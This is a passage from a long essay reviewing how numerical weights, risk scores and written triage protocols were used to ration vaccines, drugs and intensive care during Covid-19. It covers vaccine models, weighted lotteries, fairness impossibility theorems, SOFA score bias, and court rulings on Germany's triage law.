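The asterisks mean that Zarebski and colleagues rescaled each term so that the best result any policy can achieve is 0 and the worst is 1. Otherwise, the term with the largest numbers would dominate.

If the planner vaccinates everyone, side effects lead to about 1,503 hospital days in the younger group and about 69 in the older group. If those days were spread equally per person, the groups would have 1,382 and 190. Each group is 121 days away from its equal share, so the side-effect term is 242 before rescaling. The term falls to zero if the planner vaccinates all the older people but only a third of the younger ones, because the risk from vaccination is three times as high for younger people.

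### Where the values agree and where they part

With unlimited vaccine, a planner who cares only about total illness should vaccinate everyone, and so should one who puts 99 per cent of the weight on an equal burden of infection. Vaccinating younger people slows the spread of the virus to older people, and in this model that matters more than bringing the two groups' levels of illness closer together by withholding vaccine from the young.

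Equality of side effects conflicts with total health. Once the weight on equality passes about 0.1, the best policy switches from vaccinating everyone to vaccinating all older people and only about 30 per cent of younger people. More people in both groups then catch the virus.

In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, Zarebski and colleagues also limited the supply to one million doses, enough for a fifth of the city. To minimise total illness, the planner should vaccinate all the older people and give the remaining 395,000 doses to younger ones. With nearly all the weight on an equal burden of infection, the planner should leave those 395,000 doses unused. Philosophers call this levelling down, making some people worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone. In the model, it happens only when the weight on equal infection is above 0.8.

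With a million doses, the weight on equal side effects has to reach about 0.5 before the best policy changes. The planner then spreads the vaccine across both groups and leaves many older people without it. If the planner kept exactly to the ratio that equalises side effects, the doses would cover about 48 per cent of older people and 16 per cent of younger ones. Zarebski and colleagues doubt that anyone would choose such a weight, because it would make equal side effects count for at least as much as total illness.

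The published version instead varies how contagious the virus is. If each case infects nine others, putting extreme weight on equal infection again means withholding vaccine from everyone under 70. It has a different effect when each case infects only 1.5 others: more younger people are vaccinated than the city needs to prevent a large epidemic, and they suffer extra side effects to make older people whose vaccine failed safer. Both results require a weight above 0.95 on equal infection.

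### Why the best policy flips

The best policy hardly changes as the weight on equal side effects rises towards 0.1, then changes completely. Zarebski and colleagues attribute this to the slopes of the terms being weighted. As the planner vaccinates fewer younger people, inequality in side effects falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, while total illness rises at a fairly steady rate over the same range. Their weighted sum is therefore nearly a straight line, and its lowest point, which marks the best policy, is at one end. Changing the weights tilts the line, so the best policy stays at one end until the slope reverses, then jumps to the other.

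This makes compromise difficult. A planner who thought it fairest to vaccinate two-thirds of younger people would find almost no weights that led to that policy. For the least contagious virus, the policy changed more gradually as the weights changed, probably because vaccination can then stop the epidemic, which turns the straight line into a curve.

A weight of 0.1 on fairness applies to the rescaled terms. With these inputs, inequality in side effects can never exceed about 364 hospital days, while total illness can reach tens of thousands, and rescaling gives both the same range. By a rough calculation, a weight of 0.1 makes one day of unequal side effects count more than ten times as much as one day of illness, so a committee that chose 0.1 as a small concession to fairness would have misunderstood its own rule.

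In the model, a city with unlimited vaccine supply did not have to choose between minimising hospital days and treating its older residents fairly. But the calculation gives no reason to prefer a weight of 0.05 over one of 0.15 for equal side effects, and that choice decides whether about three million younger people get the vaccine. Zarebski and colleagues say that guidance on choosing the weights is beyond the scope of their method.

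The function also leaves out people's own preferences, and the planner cannot use it to decide whether coercion would be justified. Consent would be hard to add as a fourth term, at least for someone who thinks it inviolable, because a large enough gain in the other terms could then outweigh it. It would have to limit which policies the computer may consider, for example by ruling out compulsory vaccination.

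Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions*, suggest a more modest use of models. They imagine four options for contact tracing: none, voluntary phone interviews, a voluntary app that keeps its data on the phone, and a compulsory device that continuously reports everyone's location. A model could estimate how much illness each option prevents and how much personal information it reveals. Officials could then choose openly between the options without anyone having to measure privacy and illness on the same scale. Zachreson and colleagues want modellers to state which values their models contain but don't think modellers should decide the priorities.

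### When equality costs lives

Some models may show a severe trade-off where others show none. *Retrospective Analysis of Equity-Based Optimization for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation* (Stafford, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) examined the first four months of 2021 in Oregon. It divided the population by age and by race (white people and everyone else), using race as an imperfect stand-in for poor access to healthcare and risky jobs. Older people were most at risk of dying, but the racial gaps were widest among younger adults, so the doses that did most to narrow those gaps went to people who were less likely to die.

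Stafford and colleagues searched for the best vaccine allocation under each of three aims: the fewest deaths, the smallest relative gap in death rates, and both together. The percentages below are reductions compared with distributing the same amount of vaccine at random.

| Share of population vaccinated | Deaths, if deaths are the only aim | Inequality, if inequality is the only aim | Deaths and inequality, if both are aims |
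|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 81% | 57% and 56% |
| 20% | 89% | 85% | 83% and 71% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 94% and 78% |

At 10 per cent vaccine coverage, pursuing equality alone cut deaths by only 16 per cent, and some of the additional deaths were among older people from the racial minorities the policy was meant to help. The combined aim gave up four percentage points of the reduction in deaths but still more than halved the inequality. At 30 per cent coverage the aims hardly conflicted, and increasing the vaccine supply eased the conflict more than any choice of weights could.

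The combined aim also included an implicit weight, because Stafford and colleagues scaled inequality to match the size of the death toll. This convention is sensible, but someone who cared twice as much about inequality could reasonably have doubled that weight.

Later work mostly agrees that reducing inequality need not make overall outcomes much worse. In *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025) added social vulnerability, access to hospitals and essential work to a detailed simulation of Covid-19. They found that vaccine allocation could substantially reduce the disparity in outcomes with a negligible increase in disease overall. In the editorial *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling*, Zachreson, Miller and Savulescu (2025) draw a similar conclusion from a review by Rumpler and Lipsitch, though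 the review found only a few studies of the question. The editorial also describes a model of school closures in Hong Kong in which the best policy did depend on the weights given to missed school days and the cost of screening.

Covid-19 may be an easy case, because the people in most danger were also the ones whose vaccination saved the most lives. Zarebski and colleagues expect a conflict that is harder to resolve when one group spreads a disease and another dies of it. They cite a model of H1N1 influenza in which the best strategy was to vaccinate children, who were contagious but rarely became very ill. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) found a conflict of this kind in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, when they looked for the strength of intervention that would minimize the size of an epidemic. They compare the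 conflict to the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

### A lottery with weights

Hospitals in western Pennsylvania have used numerical weights on real patients. In the spring of 2020 they did not have enough remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for everyone with Covid-19 who qualified for it. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, describe how 21 hospitals in one health system held a daily lottery. Every eligible patient had some chance of treatment, and staff adjusted that chance as follows:

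- up by 25 per cent for patients from the most disadvantaged 30 per cent of neighbourhoods;
- up by 25 per cent for frontline essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery staff;
- down by 50 per cent for patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition;
- down by 50 per cent for patients already on a ventilator or a machine that oxygenates the blood, an adjustment the hospitals added when evidence showed that the drug helped such patients less.

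Each percentage is a share of the baseline chance, and the percentages are added together. White and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide from a poor neighbourhood when the baseline is 50 per cent. His two bonuses of 25 per cent each raise his chance to 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 75 per cent. A computer picks a number from 1 to 100, and he gets the drug if it is 75 or lower.

Over 24 days the hospitals had 55 courses of the drug for 93 patients. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had an average chance of 57 per cent of receiving it, compared with 48 per cent in an unweighted lottery. Black and white patients received the drug at almost the same rate, 61 and 59 per cent.

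Wang objects that the bonus for disadvantage could as easily have been 30 per cent, or 80. The hospitals had reasons to give some bonus. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) cites 242 deaths per 100,000 people in very poor populations, compared with 104 in populations with little poverty. But a bonus matching that gap would be about 130 per cent. The Pennsylvania Department of Health recommended only "somewhat increased chances", which fits 25 or 30 per cent better than 80 but gives no reason to prefer 25 to 30.

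Suppose the hospitals had used only the bonus for disadvantage, which applied to 45 per cent of patients, and had given out exactly 55 courses. A bonus of 25 per cent would have given disadvantaged patients a 66 per cent chance of treatment and everyone else 53 per cent. At 30 per cent the chances would have been 68 and 52 per cent, and at 80 per cent they would have been 78 and 43 per cent. Wang's objection to choosing 25 over 30 per cent is therefore correct, but that choice changes each group's chances by only about one or two percentage points. Choosing between 25 and 80 per cent changes them by about 10 to 12 points, so that choice needs a reason.

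The best defence of the weight is that people chose it by a reasonable procedure and could change it. Specialists in ethics, economics and medicine designed the lottery, and a committee of patients and families endorsed it. A lottery also reduces the effect of a poorly chosen weight, because a low-priority patient still has a chance. In a strict ranking, a slightly different weight can move someone from certain treatment to none.

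The same health system later chose a much larger bonus. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery for 450 doses of a preventive drug among 10,834 patients with severely weakened immune systems. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were entered twice, which roughly doubled their chances. They won 29 per cent of the doses, compared with about 17 per cent in a simulated lottery without weights.

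However, only three of the 41 Black patients who won a dose received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Staff reached a smaller share of the Black winners by phone, a smaller share of those they reached agreed to the injection, and a larger share turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had caught Covid-19. With the extra entry, Black patients had won about nine more doses than they would have in an even draw, but nearly all of that gain disappeared before the injections.

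### What a risk score cannot equalise

People can adjust weights until they are content with them, but in medical prediction some kinds of fair treatment are mathematically impossible to combine, whatever the weights. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Her argument applies equally to a hospital model that flags patients who will probably need intensive care.

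Four quantities describe how such a model performs in any group of patients:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of the group who will in fact need intensive care.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who will need it.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of patients needing intensive care whom the model misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of patients not needing it whom the model flags anyway.

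In a group of N patients, pN will need intensive care, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N patients who don't need intensive care gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical. The first still differs whenever prevalence differs, so the false positive rates must differ as well. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, while prevalence is 10 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. For 1,000 patients in each:

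| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will need intensive care | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 53 | 160 |
| Will not need intensive care | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 5.9% | 22.9% |

A patient who doesn't need intensive care is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group B as in group A. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. The hospital could instead set the false positive rate at 10 per cent in both groups and still miss 20 per cent of the patients who need care. But a flag would then be right 47 per cent of the time in group A and 77 per cent in group B, so doctors would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the patient's group.

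Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that give probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three requirements. A score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent risk in every group, the average score of patients who will need care should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of patients who won't. A model can satisfy all three only if prevalence is equal across groups or its predictions are perfect. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those conditions.

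These theorems show that no formula set in advance can equalize every measure at once. A hospital can still choose one measure to equalize beforehand, and the choice should depend on what happens to flagged patients. If they only get closer monitoring, a false alarm does little harm and a missed case could be fatal, so equal false negative rates matter most. If they are forced to isolate, false alarms take away people's freedom, and a false alarm rate four times as high in one group is hard to defend.

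The gap also depends on PPV. If PPV were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates in the example would be 1.0 and 3.8 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to less than three. A hospital may therefore do more for fairness by improving its model than by debating which rate to equalise.

All the rates depend on what the hospital counts as needing care. The American tool that Leslie describes could have had equal error rates in predicting cost and still underestimated how ill Black patients were. Keithley and colleagues found a similar problem in vaccine planning, where programming the computer to reduce disparity had very limited value if the epidemic model had ignored disparity.

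## How priority rules written in advance worked during Covid-19

Hospitals and governments had plenty of ethical guidance when Covid-19 arrived, but doctors could not use most of it to decide which of two patients should get the last bed. In *Why ethical frameworks fail to deliver in a pandemic* (2023), Degeling, Williams and colleagues distinguish guidance that lists values or questions for officials to consider from protocols that give a final answer. They call the first kind "laundry list" frameworks and point out that officials can use the same list to justify quite different conclusions.

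Early in the pandemic, the ethics committee of Ireland's National Rehabilitation Hospital asked for a quick review of the values that should guide the sharing of scarce resources. The resulting review, *Ethical values and principles to guide the fair allocation of resources* (O'Sullivan, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2022), found 31 values in 169 papers. Equity came up most often, followed by reciprocity, the idea that society owes support to people who take risks for it. Some of the values conflicted. Protecting the public can mean restricting liberty, and a nurse's duty to care for patients can expose her to dangers that her employer has a duty to protect her from. A committee may find a value it had forgotten in such a list, but it still has to decide which value comes first. Leslie's doubt about a "moral formula" therefore applies to protocols, and the pandemic strained several of them.

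### How an organ-failure score ranks patients

American states have plans, called crisis standards of care, for emergencies that overwhelm their hospitals. Under these plans, hospitals stop treating patients in order of arrival and give intensive care to those most likely to survive. Most of the plans include a triage protocol, a written rule for who gets scarce treatment first, based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

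To calculate the score, staff give a patient between 0 and 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for worse function:

- lungs, from the oxygen in the blood;
- circulation, from blood pressure;
- kidneys, from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove;
- liver, from bilirubin, another waste product;
- blood clotting, from the platelet count;
- brain, from a standard test of consciousness.

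The total score runs from 0 to 24, and the protocol uses it to sort patients into tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three systems that many hospitals and states copied.

| Priority | Pennsylvania system | New York system | Maryland system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
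| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | no fourth tier | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only the highest tier gets intensive care, so a patient with 7 points would get a bed under the New York system but not the Pennsylvania one. In a mild shortage, every tier except the lowest gets intensive care. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illnesses.

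### Does the score misjudge Black patients?

A rule that ranks people by a score for their chance of survival is fair on its own terms only if the same score means the same chance for everyone. Miller and colleagues tested this on the records of 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 Black and white patients admitted to 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 15 per cent of the stays. The researchers calculated each patient's score around the time of admission and compared it with whether the patient left hospital alive.

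Black and white patients had the same median score, 4, but Black patients in the first tier were less likely to die. In the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 per cent of their stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 per cent for white patients, and the gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the other two systems. When Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, Black patients in Pennsylvania's first tier had 35 per cent lower odds of death than white patients. In their model of the whole range of scores, Black patients had only 2 per cent lower odds of death than white patients with equivalent scores.

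They then estimated how many Black patients the score would wrongly give lower priority. Raising the cut-offs for Black patients by two points made the odds of death equal among the Black and white patients who qualified for treatment. By that standard, the score had wrongly excluded the patients who qualified only after the change. In a severe shortage, these patients accounted for 15.6 per cent of Black patients' stays under the Pennsylvania system, 9.0 per cent under New York's and 6.5 per cent under Maryland's. In a mild shortage, the Pennsylvania figure was 2.3 per cent, but that was more than half of the Black patients who would have gone without a bed.

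The figure of 15.6 per cent probably overstates how many people a more accurate score would have admitted. It comes from equalising the average risk of two groups, whereas a hospital trying to save the most lives would compare patients close to the cut-off. In Pennsylvania's second tier, Black patients died in 10.9 per cent of stays and white patients in 12.4 per cent, a real but modest difference. Many of the Black patients whom the higher cut-off added to the first tier would have been at greater risk than most of the white patients already there.

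The kidney points seem to explain part of the error. Black patients tend to have more creatinine in their blood than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, and at the same kidney score their odds of death were 9 per cent lower. At the same platelet score, however, their odds of death were higher by about as much. Miller and colleagues could not establish the cause, and none of their patients had Covid-19.

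*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites another pre-pandemic study, of 166,751 intensive care patients, in which SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* examined 2,320 Covid-19 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals in 2020 and found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or higher. This would have put more Black patients in a lower priority tier, but it isn't evidence of a mistake unless those patients also survived more often than their scores predicted.

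Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, made that comparison with pandemic patients. They studied 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022, in a sample chosen so that 90 per cent of admissions had tested positive for Covid-19. They built their models on the Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on ten hospitals around St Louis. The table gives the share of periods on life support at those ten hospitals that ended in death or a move to hospice care.

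| Patients | Deaths predicted from SOFA | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| White | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |

The score overestimated Black patients' risk again, by 1.6 percentage points, but its errors about age were far larger. It also predicted deaths poorly. Given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA would have assigned the higher risk to the one who died only 54 per cent of the time, and New York's tiers 51 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. Adding age raised the figure to 62 per cent. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* also found that age was the better predictor for Covid-19, although SOFA had done better than age in an earlier group of intensive care patients. So a protocol that a state had checked carefully against past patients could still have been a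 poor guide to a new disease.

States left age out partly for legal reasons. In 2020 the civil rights office of the federal health department advised hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes about age or disability, and many states then removed age from their protocols or gave it less weight. The advice was not binding and no court tested it. Hermsen and colleagues think the law allows hospitals to use age as evidence of something they cannot measure directly, such as the chance of survival, and that leaving it out would lead to more deaths. They also hoped including age would help Black patients, who tend to become critically ill younger. But adding age lowered the prediction for Black patients only from 13.6 to 13.4 per cent, so most of the error remained.

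Theorems about risk scores show that a hospital cannot equalise every kind of error between groups at once. That limit is little excuse for a score that is too high for one group, because people can correct it, for example by changing how the score counts creatinine.

None of the 22 hospitals activated its triage protocol, so these studies show how the rule would have ranked patients. Nobody knows whether doctors would have followed it.

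### England's frailty guidance

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, published a rapid guideline on critical care for Covid-19 on 20 March 2020. NICE asked doctors to rate every adult on admission on the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 for very fit people to 9 for terminally ill people. Doctors would normally regard patients who scored below 5 as suitable for critical care, but had to consider whether it was appropriate for those who scored 5 or more.

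A person's score on the scale depends heavily on how much help they need with everyday life. In an older patient, needing help with shopping or washing is often a sign that the body is wearing out. A 30-year-old with a learning disability may need the same help and have a perfectly healthy heart and lungs, but could easily score 6 or 7. Disability charities protested, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On 25 March, NICE amended the guideline so that doctors would not use the scale for younger people or anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and would assess these patients individually instead.

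NICE corrected this mistake within five days because it had published the rule, and the people at risk could read it. But the correction applied the scale to a narrower group and left doctors to judge everyone else without one. This removed the danger that a bad standard posed to disabled patients, but it also left them without the protection of a common standard.

### Stanford's vaccine algorithm

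In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had about 5,000 first doses of vaccine for its staff. It ranked staff with an algorithm, a simple points formula that used no machine learning. Staff gained points for their age, for the amount of Covid-19 in their job or department, and for criteria from state guidance. Only seven of the more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors still in specialist training, ranked high enough for the first round, although many of them were treating Covid-19 patients every day.

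Residents are mostly young, so they earned few points for age. Because they rotate between departments, the formula also had no fixed workplace from which to calculate their exposure. They protested on 18 December, and Stanford's leaders apologised and revised the plan.

The formula's values were reasonable, and the residents could have accepted them, since age and exposure both affect a person's risk. The data caused the failure. Anyone could have found the problem in minutes by counting the chosen staff by job title before announcing the list. The episode is therefore strong evidence for checking a rule's results before using it, and only weak evidence against writing rules in advance.

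### Germany's triage law

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine. Nine people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect them if beds ran out.

The Federal Constitutional Court decided in favour of eight of the complainants on 16 December 2021. Its order, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), rests on Article 3(3) of the constitution, which prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court reasoned that this clause also requires the state to protect disabled people from discrimination by others. Parliament usually has wide freedom in how it provides this protection. But people who need a ventilator cannot protect themselves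 or go elsewhere, and their lives are at stake, so the court held that parliament had to act and had violated the constitution by doing nothing.

The judges objected to ranking patients by long-term life expectancy, because disabled people would then regularly come last, but not to ranking them by their chance of surviving the acute illness. This seems to rule out the later steps of Savulescu and colleagues' ventilator algorithm, which depend on how long and how well patients would live afterwards. DIVI had said that only the current illness counted, but the court found its recommendations unclear. The recommendations referred to a frailty scale that its designers had never intended for disabled people. Many disabled people need daily help, which could make them look frail. The same risk had forced NICE to change its guideline.

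The court also held that human dignity, which is inviolable under the German constitution, forbids weighing one life against another but does not stop parliament from setting criteria for scarce treatment. Parliament could choose criteria, procedures, a second doctor's agreement, better training or some mixture of these.

According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. The section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree, with a third to settle disagreements. The law also prohibited doctors from taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. The order of arrival therefore still mattered a great deal,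 because a patient already on a ventilator would keep it even if someone with a much better chance of survival arrived an hour later.

Intensive care doctors then brought their own complaints, and in an order of 23 September 2025, published that November, the court declared section 5c void. It started from Article 12(1), which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. For doctors, this includes deciding whether and how to treat a patient. A law may restrict that freedom only if the right legislature has passed it, and the court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. Germany's constitution leaves legislation to the 16 states unless it gives a subject to the federation. The federation may legislate on measures against communicable diseases, but Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, quotes the court's reasoning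 that such measures must help to contain or prevent a disease. A triage rule deals only with the shortage that a disease has caused, and section 5c also applied to patients who needed care for other reasons.

The judges therefore never examined whether the criteria were good. They rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because it did not concern specific treatment decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike the law down.

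The ruling left Germany as it was in December 2021, with a constitutional duty to protect disabled patients in triage but no law that did so. Some doctors still read it as favouring judgement over rules. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomes the ruling on the ground that no law can ever regulate triage. The court did not say this, and its 2021 order suggests otherwise. The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) replied that the duty to protect disabled people still stands and that the court had not found the ban on withdrawing treatment unlawful. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree quickly on uniform rules.

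### The case against frameworks, from people who built them

Degeling and colleagues had worked on government-funded projects since 2015 to write ethical frameworks, one for new disease surveillance technology and another for scarce influenza vaccine. The pandemic changed their minds, and they now think no framework can reliably give officials the ethical guidance they need in such an emergency. They offer three main reasons.

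People who write a priority framework have to choose how general to make it before they know what will happen. If it is too general, it treats different problems alike. If it is too specific, it won't fit other settings and may stop people from thinking of alternatives. One example is northern Italy in the first wave, where health workers had to apply criteria for rationing intensive care. Some hospitals didn't accept that they had to compete for scarce beds and found ways to share them, which avoided many of the life-and-death choices that the criteria were meant to settle.

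Facts can also change faster than written rules. A new variant, a vaccine or the side effects of a lockdown can create a conflict between two values that previously supported the same policy. Many governments took a precautionary approach, but Degeling and colleagues observe that "precaution" can mean waiting until the evidence for a measure is clear, or acting at once on whatever evidence there is to prevent the worst outcome. These are nearly opposite instructions. Precautionary measures were also hard to withdraw, even when they caused harm such as loneliness or missed treatment for other diseases.

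The third problem is that it may be unclear whom the framework is for. Canada's national advisory committee on immunisation set its vaccine priorities through an established procedure covering ethics, equity, feasibility and acceptability, drawing on expert consultation and surveys of the public. The provinces followed its recommendations to varying degrees. In some provinces, paramedics, firefighters, teachers and transport workers asked why they were not on the list. Degeling and colleagues judge that the vaccination programme largely succeeded but missed the equity goals central to the procedure.

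The Italian example is the most persuasive, because it shows that a rule for allocating beds can distract people from finding more of them. But looking for more beds helps only while a hospital within reach has a free one, and a protocol can easily begin with an instruction to look. In Canada the committee gave a fairly clear answer and the provinces were free to ignore it, so the example is better evidence about who had authority than about whether the committee's priorities were right. A protocol can also change when the facts do. The Pennsylvania hospitals that ran the weighted lottery for remdesivir adjusted its odds when new evidence about the drug appeared.

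### The case for protocols

Doctors without a protocol still have to choose between patients, and there are good reasons to worry about how. Expert bodies told Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that medical staff often misjudge the quality of disabled people's lives, work under great time pressure and are influenced by unconscious stereotypes. DIVI warned that without clear criteria, hospitals would often allocate beds ad hoc. A written rule should at least make two doctors in the same hospital treat similar patients alike. Despite its concerns about frailty, the court accepted that a scale can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent. Several authors reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues also wanted a structured approach, planned in advance, for the sake of fairness.

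Rules can also ease the burden on the people who apply them. DIVI called the lack of legal certainty an "unbearable" burden on doctors. But the doctors who brought the later case evidently found the law a burden too, so relief probably depends on whether doctors agree with the rule and trust it to protect them.

Another advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can test it. Miller and colleagues could measure SOFA's error because anyone can calculate the score from old records, whereas nobody can rerun a doctor's unwritten judgements on 95,549 patients. Protocols therefore look worse by comparison than they are, because their errors leave evidence. Rules that work also attract less attention than rules that cause a protest, so a collection of well-known cases will contain too many failures.

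Nobody observed the same ward, with the same patients and the same shortage, both with and without a priority rule, so the evidence can't show whether the rules worked better than doctors' own judgment. The SOFA studies compare the score with patients' outcomes, and a score that predicts these barely better than chance is a poor basis for rationing. But doctors' predictions might have been more or less accurate than the score, and more or less biased. Researchers could learn some of this without a crisis by asking doctors to rank real patients on admission, then comparing those rankings with the protocol's and with who survived.

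Other researchers have proposed that, instead of relying on a framework, officials try a policy, look at its consequences for different groups and adjust it, with ethicists and representatives of vulnerable people taking part throughout. Degeling and colleagues concluded that this approach does not solve the problems they had found with frameworks. It needs agencies that can collect feedback and change course quickly, which large organisations rarely do, and it may be slow. Frequent changes can also look like mistakes and reduce public trust in officials. Degeling and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a permanent advisory body that deals with ethical questions in ordinary times, so that officials already know and trust it when an emergency begins. Such a body could also maintain a protocol. If people with learning disabilities had sat on a panel that read NICE's guideline before 20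 March, they would probably have seen what was wrong with it.

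## How the public, officials and research teams weigh values under pressure

An advisory body that maintains a triage protocol has to consider both whether the protocol is sound and how people will react to it. Psychologists have tested some of these reactions, and their results are awkward for anyone who wants leaders to weigh values in public.

### Trust in leaders who accept harm for the greater good

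*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and Crockett, 2021) describes an experiment with 23,929 people in 22 countries, run in November and December 2020 as new Covid-19 cases approached a peak. Participants read short statements by leaders about dilemmas that people were debating at the time.

Three of the dilemmas involved instrumental harm, which means harming some people to do more good overall. They were about whether young people should get priority for ventilators, whether to consider lifting a lockdown, and whether everyone should have to carry a device that continuously tracked their movements. The other two involved impartial beneficence, which means treating everyone's welfare as equally important. They were about whether a country should send a new medicine or scarce protective equipment wherever people needed it most, or serve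 its own citizens first.

A utilitarian accepts both instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, but participants reacted to them in opposite ways. The table shows average trust in each leader, on a scale from 1 to 7, among the 17,591 people who passed a comprehension check.

| Type of dilemma | Leader who took the utilitarian side | Leader who took the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 |
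| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 |

In another task, participants voted for one of two leaders to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Participants had a 21 per cent chance of voting for the utilitarian after a dilemma about instrumental harm and a 50 per cent chance after one about impartial beneficence. The votes are weaker evidence because almost half the participants failed the comprehension check for this task, and a second statistical analysis, also planned in advance, put the figures at 30 and 49 per cent and did not meet its threshold for significance. Five dilemmas are also a small sample of the choices leaders face, even when many people judge them.

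The leaders' statements were blunt. The leader who wanted compulsory tracking devices, for example, said that "sometimes you have to sacrifice the right to privacy for the greater good". A leader who proposed the same devices but promised to delete the data after three weeks might have lost less trust. Familiarity with tracking may also matter. Five of the countries, including Israel and South Korea, already had compulsory contact tracing. In those countries, the gap between reactions to the two types of dilemma was 1.13 points with the tracking dilemma included and 1.55 without it. Leaders there therefore seem to have lost less trust by supporting compulsory tracking than by accepting harm in the other two dilemmas.

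Before collecting their data, Everett and colleagues suggested that if their hypothesis held, leaders should think carefully before commenting on dilemmas that policy cannot resolve. If a leader loses trust over ventilators, fewer people may follow their advice about masks. But a minister who has to decide whether tracking will be compulsory cannot avoid the subject, and could avoid losing trust only by hiding the reasons for the decision.

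### Trade-offs that people refuse to consider

People sometimes object to weighing certain values at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and forbids comparing with ordinary goods such as money. They call such a comparison a taboo trade-off. The idea draws on Raz, who thought that some comparisons damage the thing compared. For example, putting a dollar value on a friendship undermines the friendship.

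Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people would feel outrage at anyone who considered such a trade-off, and more outrage the longer that person thought about it, even if the final choice protected the sacred value. They also predicted "moral cleansing", meaning that people who had merely considered a taboo trade-off would try to reaffirm their values, for instance by supporting a good cause. One experiment asked political activists about ordinary sales, such as houses, and about things that are illegal to sell in the United States, such as babies and human organs. The activists responded to the taboo sales with outrage and moral cleansing.

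In a second experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who faced a hard choice. In one version, he had to choose between paying a million dollars for a boy's liver transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. In another, he had one liver and two boys who needed it, which psychologists call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. Participants thought worse of him for deliberating at length when the choice involved money, even if he then saved the boy, but better of him for doing so when it was between the two boys.

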